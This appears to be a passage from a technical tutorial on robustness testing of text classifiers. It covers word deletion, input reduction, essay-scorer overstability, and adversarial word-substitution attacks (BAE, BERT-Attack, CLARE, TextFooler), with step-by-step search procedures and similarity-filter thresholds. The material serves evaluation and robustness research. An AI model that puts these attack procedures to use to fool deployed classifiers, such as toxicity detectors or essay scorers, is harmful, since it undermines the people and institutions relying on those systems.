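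Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021), in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, did use TF-IDF to choose the words, although they swapped them instead of deleting them. Their classifier, a multilingual relative of BERT called XLM-RoBERTa, sorted English and Russian texts into ten genres, such as instructions, legal texts and reviews. They extracted keywords for each genre as a whole, not for each text. The keywords for instructions included "tap", "device" and "screen", and those for promotional texts included "viagra" and "cialis". They then replaced a share of these words with keywords from a random other genre:

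| Share of keywords replaced | English texts with a changed prediction | Russian texts with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Lepekhin and Sharoff had expected more predictions to change, since the training texts in some genres were mostly about a few topics. The stable predictions are mostly good news, because genre is different from topic. Instructions for using a phone are still instructions if "screen" becomes "church". Editing high-scoring words usually tests sensitivity, but for this task it mostly tests invariance. Some keywords do indicate genre, such as "shall" in legal texts. The result also depends on how many of its genre's keywords a text contains, because a text with none of them stays the same even when the tester replaces 100 percent of the keywords.

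When the same researchers chose words by the model's own importance scores and tried many substitutes for each, they changed the predictions for about 36 percent of English and 51 percent of Russian texts. A search will nearly always find more failures than a fixed edit, so the gap doesn't prove that TF-IDF is a poor way to choose words. But some successful edits replaced words that TF-IDF would rank near the bottom. In one charity's appeal for members, replacing "this" with "that" changed the prediction from promotion to argument.

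### Input reduction

A classifier that keeps its prediction after a deletion passes an invariance test, but the result is only reassuring if the remaining words still support the prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how far a model can depart from this. They deleted the words that mattered least to the model, and kept going for as long as its answer stayed the same. The procedure, called input reduction, ranks words by model-based importance, the fall in the model's confidence when a word is removed, and works as follows:

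1. Calculate the importance of every word still in the input.
2. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
3. Run the model on what is left. If the answer is the same as for the original input, go back to step 1.
4. If the answer has changed, restore the last word and stop.

Feng and colleagues estimated each word's importance from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the word's embedding, instead of running the model once for each deleted word. They found that both methods selected the same words for removal. To find the shortest possible inputs, they also considered deleting any of the five least important words at each step and followed several shortened versions at once.

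One of their tasks was SQuAD, in which a model reads a paragraph and a question and marks the answer in the paragraph. They shortened only the question. In one example the paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is where the Broncos practised. The model correctly marked "Stanford University" at every stage, with these confidences in where the answer starts and ends:

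| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first word removed was "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team in the question. In most corpora, it would also have one of the highest TF-IDF scores in the sentence. A tester who deleted the lowest-scoring words first would have kept "Broncos" and never discovered that the model could make its prediction without it. Another question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

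Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to two other tasks as well. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral), and they shortened the sentence whose truth is in question. In VQA, a model answers questions about pictures, and they shortened the question. For each task they took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly, gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another, and compared the results:

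| Task | Average words left | People's score on originals | People's score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 over all SNLI | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The models gave the same answers for both versions because the procedure stops before an answer changes. It doesn't guarantee that about two words will be enough to keep the answer, or that the confidence will stay almost as high as before.

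Because input reduction is a search, its results are weak evidence of how often a model would keep its answer after an ordinary deletion. But the behaviour doesn't seem to be specific to individual models. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the original model for 81.3 percent of them. Both models had probably learned the same associations between single words and labels from the SNLI training data.

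*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart. It removes text from prompts for large language models as long as the content of the output stays the same. The prompts contained worked examples of a task. On average, 65.3 percent of a prompt's characters could be removed, and more could be removed for larger models than for smaller ones. This may be harmless, since a capable model needs few examples to understand a task. The result would be as troubling as the SQuAD one only if the removed text included something necessary for the answer.

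### Essay scores that hardly move

An unchanged output can do practical harm in automatic essay scoring, because schools and testing companies use these systems to grade real candidates. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three scorers on essays by American high-school students. They used an attribution method to divide each scorer's score for an essay among its words, then removed the words with the smallest shares first.

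Performance here means agreement with the scores that human raters gave the full essays. A BERT-based scorer kept about 95 percent of its original agreement after one word in four was deleted, and the other two scorers tolerated even more deletion. One of them, which compares each essay with graded examples in its memory, changed its scores by less than 1 percent when 40 percent of the words were deleted. In an earlier study that deleted a similar number of words without ranking them by TF-IDF, that scorer's scores fell by 20 percent. Much of the apparent stability therefore comes from which words were deleted.

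A steady score doesn't by itself show that the scorer is wrong, since a shortened essay might deserve the same grade. Singla and colleagues therefore asked two language-testing experts, each with more than five years' experience, to compare 50 edited essays from each test with the originals. For the deletion test, both experts said every time that the score should go down, and they often commented that they couldn't understand the edited essays. The steady scores were therefore too high, but by an unknown amount, because the experts didn't say how many points the essays should lose.

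### Ignoring noise or ignoring information

One of two possible explanations for an unchanged prediction is that the model ignores noise. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a method for shortening prompts, relies on this explanation. It cites psycholinguistic evidence that people can often recover the meaning of "telegraphic" text, such as a telegram or a headline, and reports that most of the large language models tested performed as well after 20 percent of the prompt was removed. The BBC News results also fit this explanation, since a classifier rarely needs "the" to recognise an article about sport.

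The model may instead be ignoring information that a reader would need. It might then be guessing, or relying on a pattern in the training data that is unrelated to the question. The SQuAD model without "Broncos" and the essay scorers are examples.

When a model keeps its prediction after words are removed, it may have ignored noise or words that matter, and its output and confidence look the same in both cases. People who haven't seen the original text can still give the right answer from the shortened version if the missing words were noise, but not if they mattered. Human F1 on SQuAD fell by almost 50 points, so for most of those questions the model ignored words that mattered.

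Without human answers for comparison, it's often impossible to tell whether a high score after words are deleted indicates a flaw in the model. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) deleted words by part of speech. Without nouns, BERT kept 94 percent of its accuracy at deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, but only 56 percent of its score for rating how similar two sentences are. Both tasks involve comparing meanings, so it would be strange if nouns mattered for only one of them. The high figure for paraphrases looks suspicious, but people might also do well on that dataset without the nouns.

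On neutral pairs in SNLI, people's accuracy fell by less than 3 points after input reduction. People who see only a fragment may well choose "neutral" because nothing follows from it, and that is the correct label for these pairs. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the single remaining word contained the necessary information.

The same problem arises whenever one label is a natural default. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied models that detect toxic Wikipedia comments. They replaced the most important words of each comment, one after another, with a symbol for an unknown word. RoBERTa never changed its prediction for 86 percent of the comments, compared with 9 percent for BERT, although the two models were about equally good on unedited comments. This does not show that RoBERTa did not use the text, because about 91 percent of the comments were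 harmless, and a harmless comment seldom becomes toxic by losing words. For these comments RoBERTa's stable prediction was right, and any change by BERT to "toxic" was a mistake.

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) separates the words that influence a large language model from the words that the answer depends on, according to a separate judge. On mathematical word problems, suppressing the necessary words lowered accuracy in every setting, while suppressing influential but unnecessary ones raised it. TF-IDF and model-based importance cannot separate words this way because they do not account for what the correct answer requires.

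### Is the shortened text simply too strange?

One objection to all these experiments is that a text with missing words is unlike anything in the model's training data, or "out of distribution", so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because information was lost. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) traces the clearest version of this argument to earlier work by Hooker and colleagues.

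The stop-word experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. On TREC-6, BERT scored 96.88 percent on raw questions and 48.80 percent on stripped ones. A BERT trained on stripped questions scored 85.64 percent on them, so they still contained enough information for that score. Lost information therefore explains at most about 11 of the 48 points, and the other 37 come from the mismatch between training and testing. For film reviews, lost information explains about 7 points and the mismatch about 2.

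Crothers and colleagues give an example of a change in prediction that only the strangeness of the masked text seems to explain. A classifier called "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with 99.1 percent confidence. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" reduced this to 71.7 percent. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8 percent, although losing two function words can't have made the text more favourable. They also found that in short texts, masking only two words was enough to move the classifier's internal representation of the text far from those of the training texts.

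How a tester removes a word affects how strange the resulting input is. In experiments on two classification datasets, Hase and colleagues compared deleting words, replacing them with BERT's mask token, and hiding them from the rest of the network. Deletion was often worse than the alternatives, by up to 4.72 points of accuracy when the same words were missing. Testers of commercial models usually have to delete words because they can only edit the text.

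One reply is that the objection concerns a different model. Hase and colleagues point out that a particular trained model's confidence undoubtedly dropped because the tester removed the words. A model trained on shortened texts might have reacted differently, but that wouldn't change what this one did. This is a good reply if the purpose is to predict how a model will behave in use. Search queries and hurried messages often lack function words, and a classifier that fails on them is a problem for its users whether it fails because the text is unfamiliar or because information is missing.

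The reply is less convincing if the purpose is to learn which words the model relies on, and Hase and colleagues themselves don't consider it sufficient. Training doesn't teach a model how to respond to kinds of input it never sees, so its response to them depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers used to initialise the network. Two copies of a model that agree on normal text may therefore disagree on shortened text, and the disagreement doesn't show what either has learned about the words.

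Another response is to include shortened texts in training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with between 50 and 95 percent of its tokens removed at random, and kept the original label. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also limits how much the tester may remove, so that test texts are never shortened more than the training texts were.

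A shortened text can keep its original label in training, even when the missing words determined that label. Over many examples, the best a model can do is learn how often each label occurs with the words that remain. If no words remain, that means predicting the most common label. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) confirms this with inputs in which every word was masked. Models trained only on normal text did worse on these inputs than a rule of always choosing the most common label, which is a clear sign that the inputs were strange to them, since no information was left to use. Models that had also trained on masked text matched the rule.

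The objection applies to unchanged predictions as well. Feng and colleagues attribute the results of input reduction to overconfidence: nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to lower its confidence when an input is meaningless. Their remedy was to fine-tune the models on reduced inputs and reward them for being unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy, *H*, which is highest when a model gives every answer the same probability. The fine-tuning maximised

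$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}}H\bigl(f(y\mid\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where *f(y | x)* is the probability that the model gives to the answer *y* for the input *x*, the first sum runs over normal examples, the second runs over reduced inputs *x̃*, and λ sets the balance between them.

After fine-tuning, accuracy on normal SQuAD questions stayed about the same, at 78.03 percent compared with 77.41 before. Input reduction left an average of 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and the question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did". People's F1 score on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths didn't make the reduced inputs any longer, so the benefit came from training on the specific inputs that had made the model overconfident.

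This is evidence that part of the original result was due to overconfidence on strange inputs, and that training can correct it. But 51.61 is still far below the 80.58 that people scored on full questions, so even the fine-tuned model often kept its answer when people could no longer find it. Someone testing a commercial model can't do either kind of retraining. At best, they can compare the chosen deletions with random deletions of the same length.

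## How does a masked language model propose a replacement word?

Replacing a word instead of deleting it avoids leaving a gap, but the text stays natural only if the new word fits its context. A masked language model such as BERT can suggest words that fit because it is trained to predict missing words from the surrounding text.

### How BERT learns to fill gaps

Devlin and colleagues took the idea for BERT's training from the cloze test, a language exercise with blanks to fill in. For each hidden token, the network computes a score *z* for every item in its vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and turns the scores into probabilities:

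$$P(w\mid\text{context})=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v}e^{z_v}}$$

The context includes the words on both sides of the blank. In "the film was not ___, and I nearly fell asleep", the words after the blank make "good" a much better guess than "bad", and a model that processes text only from left to right could not use them to fill the blank. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −ln *P*(original word | context), which is small when the original word gets a high probability.

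Without the second half, the sentence leaves many possibilities open. The following probabilities for "the film was not ___" are illustrative and do not come from BERT:

| Word | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| good | 0.12 |
| bad | 0.09 |
| funny | 0.04 |
| released | 0.03 |
| boring | 0.003 |
| dull | 0.002 |

If the original word was "dull", the loss is −ln 0.002, or about 6.2. The loss depends only on the probability of "dull", so moving some probability from "bad" to "boring" would leave it unchanged, although "boring" means almost the same as "dull". Proposing a synonym therefore doesn't lower the loss. BERT keeps the loss low over many texts by matching its probabilities to how often each word occurs in a given context, and people write both "the film was not good" and "the film was not bad". A tester who masks "good" and takes a probable substitute may therefore get a sentence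 that expresses the opposite judgement.

### BAE: mask, then replace or insert

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, built an adversarial search on these predictions. The search needs the tested classifier's probabilities but no access to its internals. The version that only replaces words works as follows:

1. Rank the words by model-based importance, deleting each in turn, and put the most important first.
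2. Mask the highest-ranked word and take BERT's 50 most probable tokens for the gap.
3. Discard stop words, tokens with a different part of speech from the original word and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. Also discard tokens that move the sentence's embedding too far from the original's.
4. Put each remaining token into the sentence and run the classifier.
5. If any of them causes an error, return the version most similar to the original text and stop. Otherwise keep the token that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and repeat from step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

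Each new mask goes into the text with the earlier replacements kept, so those replacements affect BERT's later proposals. The search fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without causing an error.

The part-of-speech filter helps keep the sentence grammatical but does little to preserve its meaning. If the original word is "dull", the filter removes "released" and keeps both "good" and "bad". Garg and Ramakrishnan give a similar example, in which BERT proposes "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". They added the antonym filter only for sentiment tasks. In other tasks, only the embedding comparison could stop "lost" from replacing "won".

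BAE can also insert a word by placing a mask to the left or right of an existing one. In one of the paper's examples, "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BAE has four modes: replace, insert, do either one at each position, or replace and then insert. An inserted word has no original to match, so the part-of-speech filter doesn't apply. The stop-word filter matters more for insertions, because "not" would fit easily into "the food was ___ good". Garg and Ramakrishnan's stop-word list, from the Python toolkit NLTK, contains "not" but lacks "never" and "hardly".

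The paper omits some details. The BAE implementation in TextAttack, a Python library of published attacks, cites correspondence in which one of the researchers explained that BAE discards word fragments from BERT's proposals. Unlike the paper, TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other. It also never edits stop words in the original text, whereas the paper filters stop words only from the substitutes.

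### BERT-Attack: one prediction for the whole sentence

The search in *BERT-ATTACK* ranks words by masking each one and measuring how much the correct label's logit falls. The logit is the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. The search then edits only a set percentage of the highest-ranked words. According to TextAttack, which again draws on correspondence, the limit was 40 percent for most datasets and was mainly meant to avoid wasting runs on very difficult texts.

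BERT-Attack finds substitutes by giving BERT the original sentence with nothing masked. BERT then predicts words for every position in one run, while BAE needs a separate run for each position it edits. But because every proposal is based on the original sentence, two substitutes may each fit that sentence and still clash with each other.

For a single-token word, BERT-Attack takes the *K* = 48 most probable candidates and removes stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. It doesn't check part of speech, on the grounds that BERT's predictions already suit the context. It tries the candidates in turn and stops at the first that causes an error, whereas BAE compares all successful candidates and chooses the one most similar to the original. If none succeeds, BERT-Attack keeps the most damaging candidate and moves on to the next word, stopping at the end of its word list.

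Rare words need a different procedure, because BERT splits them into several tokens. For a word with *t* tokens, BERT-Attack forms every combination of the *K* candidates at each position, which gives *Kᵗ* combinations. With *K* = 48, that is 2,304 for a two-token word and 110,592 for a three-token word. BERT then scores each combination by its perplexity, which is low for probable sequences, and the search keeps the best *K*. Skipping these words instead made the search only slightly weaker, with accuracy after the attack on restaurant reviews at 7.1 percent instead of 5.1.

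The number of candidates, *K*, differs between software libraries. TextAttack now defaults to 8 because 48 made the search too slow, while OpenAttack, a similar library, uses 36. *BERT-ATTACK* found that the search succeeds more often as *K* grows, so two researchers who both report results for "BERT-Attack" may have run searches of different strength.

The stop-word rules can also change which failures a tester finds. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier compares "Some rooms have balconies" with the claim that all of the rooms have them. Replacing "Some" with "Many" changed the classifier's answer from contradiction to neutral. TextAttack's version would not make this edit because it does not replace stop words, and "some" is on NLTK's stop-word list.

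### CLARE: replace, insert or merge

CLARE, the program from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, chooses among three actions at each position. It can mask a word and replace it, insert a mask after the word, or merge two neighbouring words into one mask. A smaller version of RoBERTa fills the masks. A news report about "the government's cybersecurity chief" shows the difference:

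| Action | Text with the mask | Some of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's ___ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, intelligence |
| Merge | the government's ___ | chief, consultant, administrator |

Filling the merged position with "chief" amounts to deleting "cybersecurity".

CLARE keeps every token that has a probability above 0.005 and passes a similarity filter. Since the probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 tokens can qualify, and the average was 42. Few tokens qualify where the context nearly determines the missing word. If none qualify, CLARE drops that action. BAE starts with 50 tokens at every position, however improbable the lowest-ranked ones are.

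CLARE next runs the tested classifier on each candidate. If *a*(*x*) is the text *x* after an action *a*, and *y* is the correct label, the action's score is

$$s(a)=-p_f\bigl(y\mid a(x)\bigr)$$

where *p_f* is the classifier's probability. The best score belongs to the action that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability. CLARE finds the best action at each position, ranks the positions by these scores and applies the actions in that order. It stops when the classifier makes an error or when it reaches a preset number of actions. It allows only one action per position, so it can't merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace that with "Boston".

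CLARE's ranking uses the effect of the edit itself, whereas BAE and BERT-Attack rank a position by the effect of removing its word. Removal is an imperfect guide to what a particular substitute will do, because a word may contribute almost nothing to a prediction while one of its possible replacements contributes a lot. In tests by Li and colleagues, a version of CLARE that could only replace words did better than BERT-Attack, and they suggest the ranking as the reason. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the ranking, because the two programs also use different masked language models and only CLARE hides the original word.

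This way of ranking takes many more runs of the classifier. For a news text of 46 words, trying three actions at each word with 42 candidates per action would take up to about 5,800 runs. BERT-Attack averaged 213 on news texts of about the same length. The actual number for CLARE is below 5,800 because it merges words only within noun phrases, to keep the output grammatical.

CLARE has no part-of-speech filter for its other two actions and relies on a threshold on the masked language model's probabilities. To test what the threshold contributes, Li and colleagues replaced it with a random draw of 200 tokens at each position and kept the similarity filter. The edited texts became considerably less fluent, with perplexity under GPT-2, a separate language model, rising from 86.0 to 162.8 and added grammatical errors per text rising from 0.17 to 0.71.

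### Masking the word or leaving it visible

BAE and CLARE hide the original word, so BERT or RoBERTa has only the context to go on. BERT-Attack leaves it visible. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, compared both choices with a compromise that sets 30 percent of the word's embedding to zero, so that BERT receives only vague information about it. Their example was "strong" in a sentence about a wine that is "too strong to drink". In a supplement to the paper, Zhou and colleagues counted how often BERT's first 50 proposals included at least one substitute that human annotators had suggested, using 201 words in ten sentences each:

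| What BERT receives | First proposals for "strong" | At least one human substitute in the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A mask | hot, thick, sweet, much | 79.5% |
| The word itself | stronger, strongly, hard, much | 90.3% |
| A partly erased word | tough, powerful, potent, hard | 94.2% |

When the word is masked, the model proposes other faults that a wine might have. When the word is visible, the proposals stay closer to "strong", but two of the four are just other forms of it, and "too stronger to drink" is ungrammatical. The model proposed "powerful" and "potent" only when the word was partly erased.

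These percentages overstate the quality of the proposals, because one good word among 50 counts as a success. BERT's first choice matched a human substitute only 9.2 percent of the time when the original word was visible and 5.7 percent when it was masked. An adversarial search tries dozens of proposals and keeps the one that most harms the tested model's prediction, so it may well choose a bad substitute.

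Leaving the word visible creates another problem. Zhou and colleagues report that the original word then gets about 99.99 percent of the probability, and all the possible substitutes share the rest. This happens because of how BERT was trained. Devlin and colleagues masked 80 percent of the tokens BERT had to predict, replaced 10 percent with random tokens and left 10 percent unchanged. Suppose again that "dull" has a probability of 0.002 in its context. A random draw from 30,000 tokens produces "dull" with a probability of about 0.00003. If "dull" appears at a position BERT has to predict, it is therefore about 60 times as likely to be the original word as a random replacement.

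A perfect predictor would give "dull" about 98 percent of the probability and divide the rest as if the word were masked. It would not favour synonyms, because training never rewards that preference, even when the word is visible. BERT's proposals are closer to the original word than this, probably because the network represents similar words by similar vectors, so the visible word also raises the probability of words like it. This side effect is useful but unreliable. *BERT-ATTACK* acknowledges in its conclusion that its candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

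Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022), in *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, compared several ways of giving a model information about the original word. They could not reproduce Zhou and colleagues' best results, and in their experiments BERT without special additions did better than Zhou and colleagues had reported. But they also found that leaving the word visible works significantly better than masking it. The tester then has to remove the original word from the list of proposals. Without this step, the share of correct first choices by Arefyev and colleagues' best system fell from 49.5 to 0.4 percent.

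Other methods put a blank where the replacement will go but keep the original word elsewhere in the input. To replace "fly" in "Let me fly away!", one method gives the model "Let me fly and ___ away!", and another gives it the full sentence followed by a copy with "fly" blanked out. *Tracing Text Provenance via Context-Aware Lexical Substitution* (2021) uses the second method with BERT, because masking alone loses the original word's meaning.

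Arefyev and colleagues' best system instead combined two probabilities. For a substitute *s*, an original word *t* and a context *C*, the combined probability is

$$P(s\mid C,t)\propto\frac{P(s\mid C)\,P(s\mid t)}{P(s)^{\beta}}$$

The first factor measures how well *s* fits the context, and the second measures how close its embedding is to that of *t*. The denominator reduces the advantage of frequent words, and β controls by how much. For example, "good" and "boring" could both be substitutes for "dull". If their context probabilities are 0.12 and 0.003, and their closeness probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.05, the products are 0.000024 for "good" and 0.00015 for "boring". With β at zero, "boring" is about six times as probable as "good", although "good" is 40 times as probable based on context alone.

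### Synonym lists that ignore the context

TextFooler, the program described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), finds substitutes using a fixed set of word embeddings instead of a masked language model. The embeddings are designed to place synonyms close together, and TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours of the original word with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The rest of its search is similar to BAE's, because BAE copied much of it. TextFooler ranks words by the effect of deleting them, skips stop words, keeps candidates with the right part of speech and compares sentence embeddings.

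A synonym list gives the same replacements for a word in every sentence, whatever the word means there. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that such a list may give "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", while a model that uses the context could give "terrible". In their experiments, TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which reads much better, although "enough" is fainter praise than "many".

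One advantage of a fixed list is that a tester can check the substitutes for a word once and use them in every text, while BERT's proposals change with each sentence. The embeddings also help keep antonyms apart from synonyms, which BERT's training does not do. BAE and BERT-Attack both filter out antonyms with the same kind of embeddings in sentiment tasks, so there they depend partly on the sort of resource they were meant to replace.

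A program that takes substitutes from a list can't replace a word the list doesn't contain. Li and colleagues note that TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" in the news report because the word was missing from its vocabulary. BERT can propose a substitute for any position, but unless a program combines word fragments, as BERT-Attack does, each substitute must be one of about 30,000 tokens, which exclude many rare words and technical terms.

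### Random replacement without a search

The contextual augmenter in nlpaug picks words to replace and uses BERT or a related model to propose substitutes. It draws each substitute from that model's 100 most probable tokens, without running the tested model. By default, it makes the same number of edits as the library's TF-IDF function. A tester can supply a list of words to leave alone, but the function has no settings for parts of speech, antonyms or similarity.

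The method neither favors edits that cause errors nor avoids edits that change the meaning, and the risk of changing the meaning grows with the number of edits. A 20-word text gets six replacements by default. If each replacement independently has a 10 percent chance of changing the correct label, the chance that all six are harmless is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, so almost half of such texts would contain at least one damaging edit.

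### TF-IDF for the positions, BERT for the substitutes

Choosing a position and choosing a substitute are separate decisions, so a tester can use TF-IDF for the first and BERT for the second. The procedure is:

1. Score the words of the text by TF-IDF on a suitable corpus.
2. Select a fixed share from the bottom of the ranking for an invariance test or from the top for a sensitivity test. Skip protected words such as negations.
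3. Let BERT propose substitutes for each selected word, with the word masked or visible.
4. Remove the original word, fragments and candidates that fail the grammar or similarity filters.
5. Take the most probable remaining candidate, or draw one at random, and run the tested model once on the finished text.

BERT's main advantage over the replacement rule of Xie and colleagues is better substitutes. It tends to propose common words that fit the sentence, whereas their rule often inserts rare words.

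An invariance test can't use the filters from BAE and BERT-Attack unchanged, because most low-importance words are stop words. In "the film was not dull", the three lowest-scoring words are "the", "was" and "not", all on NLTK's stop-word list. TextAttack's versions of the two attacks would skip all three. BAE's own filters would allow the edits but reject most of the natural substitutes, such as "this" for "the" or "is" for "was", because those are also stop words. Dropping the stop-word filter solves this but lets BERT replace "not" with "very". The tester needs to replace the general filter with a short list of protected words, such as "not".

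For top-ranked words, replacement is a less predictable sensitivity test than deletion. Deleting "dull" removes the judgement. If BERT replaces "dull" with "boring", the judgement remains, and the tested model should keep its prediction. If BERT chooses "good", the correct label changes, and the prediction should change too. If it chooses "funny", the correct label may be open to dispute. Top-ranked words also tend to be rare, so BERT is more likely to split them into fragments, and a single-token substitute will usually be more general than the original.

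If the tester ranks the words by model-based importance instead, the edits concentrate on the words that the tested model relies on. *BERT-ATTACK* includes an experiment that shows how much the order matters. The task was to decide how two sentences are related, and the classifier's accuracy was 85.1 percent before the attack:

| Order in which the search edits words | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed |
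|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

Starting with the most important words made the search stronger and reduced the number of edits. But even when it started with the least important words, accuracy fell by about 58 points, three quarters of the 77 points lost with the best order. The edited sentences average about 11 words, so 15 percent of a sentence is only one or two words. Most of the damage therefore came from trying many substitutes and keeping the most harmful, and less from choosing which words to replace. A TF-IDF order would probably give a result between those in the first and last rows.

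A test can still be adversarial when the tester uses TF-IDF to choose which words to replace. If the tester runs the tested model on 50 substitutes for each low-importance word and keeps the most damaging one, the test is a search for failures. To measure typical behaviour, the tester has to choose both the words to replace and their substitutes without using the tested model's outputs.

If all the models are tested on the same edited texts, people need to check only one set. If each model gets its own edited texts, one model may fail more often than another because it is less robust or because its texts lost more of their meaning.

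## How does embedding similarity filter the proposed words?

BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE and TextFooler all compare embeddings to reject proposed words that would change the meaning of the text. An encoder *E*, a network that turns a text into a vector, supplies the embeddings, and the similarity threshold *t* is the lowest cosine similarity that the program accepts. For each proposed word, the filter works as follows:

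1. Put the word into the text *x*, which gives the edited text *x\**.
2. Compute the embeddings *E(x)* and *E(x\*)*.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Keep the edit if the cosine is at least *t*, and discard it otherwise.

All four programs use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Google released in 2018. They differ in how much text they compare and in how similar the original and altered versions have to be.

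### Words, windows and whole texts

A word-level filter compares the vector of the original word with the vector of its substitute. It ignores the surrounding sentence, so it has the same weakness as a synonym list. Jin and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" have similar meanings when they describe what evidence does, but "testify" can't describe showing someone money.

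A whole-text filter encodes the complete original and edited texts, so the context can influence the result, but one changed word in a long text barely changes the vector. A windowed filter encodes only the words around the edit, usually 15, so that an edit affects the similarity score as much in a long review as in a short one.

The published thresholds are incomplete and partly wrong. The last column of this table comes from TextAttack, whose developers examined released code and wrote to some of the researchers:

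| Filter | Encoder | What it compares | Threshold in the paper | Threshold according to TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, words | Counter-fitted word vectors | The two words | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| TextFooler, text | USE | 15-word window | No number | 0.88 |
| BAE | USE | 15-word window | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| BERT-Attack | USE | Whole text | No number | 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB (long film reviews), 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI (sentence pairs) |
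| CLARE | USE | 15-word window | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues reuse CLARE's way of proposing words in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack through Probability Difference Guided Beam Search* (2022), and also give CLARE's threshold as 0.7.

The values 0.88 and 0.98 are cosine similarities converted from angular similarity thresholds. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians. According to TextAttack, TextFooler's code leaves out the division by π, so its threshold of 0.5 requires 1 − θ ≥ 0.5. The largest angle it accepts is therefore 0.5 radians (29 degrees), which has a cosine of about 0.88. With the division, the code would have accepted any angle up to 90 degrees and rejected almost nothing.

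BAE's code builds on TextFooler's and has the same omission. Its threshold of 0.8 therefore allows an angle of at most 0.2 radians between embeddings, which means a cosine similarity of at least about 0.98. TextAttack converts the 0.8 to an angular similarity of 0.936 but then uses that number as a cosine threshold, so its version of BAE is looser than the original code and stricter than the paper.

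The windowed filters reject few replacements in short texts. One of BAE's developers told TextAttack's developers that texts of fewer than 15 words get a threshold of 0.1, which accepts nearly everything. TextAttack's versions of BAE, CLARE and TextFooler skip the check for these texts. So the filter would probably not stop BERT from changing "the food was good" to "the food was bad", which is the example Garg and Ramakrishnan use to explain why BAE needs a filter.

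The exemption may also explain a result reported by Jin and colleagues. When they switched off TextFooler's text filter, the average similarity of its successful edits fell from 0.65 to 0.58 on film-review sentences, which average 20 words. On SNLI, where the edited sentences average eight words, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.44. They suggest that the encoder, USE, is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. But if the program hardly checked the short sentences, switching off the filter would have made little difference with any encoder.

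One of BERT-Attack's developers told TextAttack's developers that they removed edited texts with low similarity only after the search had finished. A damaging edit that falls below the threshold therefore counts as a failed attack, whereas the other programs discard it during the search and try another word. The same developer called the USE score "not a golden metric".

### Why antonyms pass the filter

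Encoders learn about words from the contexts in which they occur, and antonyms occur in much the same contexts. People call films, food and weather both good and bad, and put "very" before either word. These invented counts show how often three words might occur near four others:

| | film | food | very | weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| bad | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
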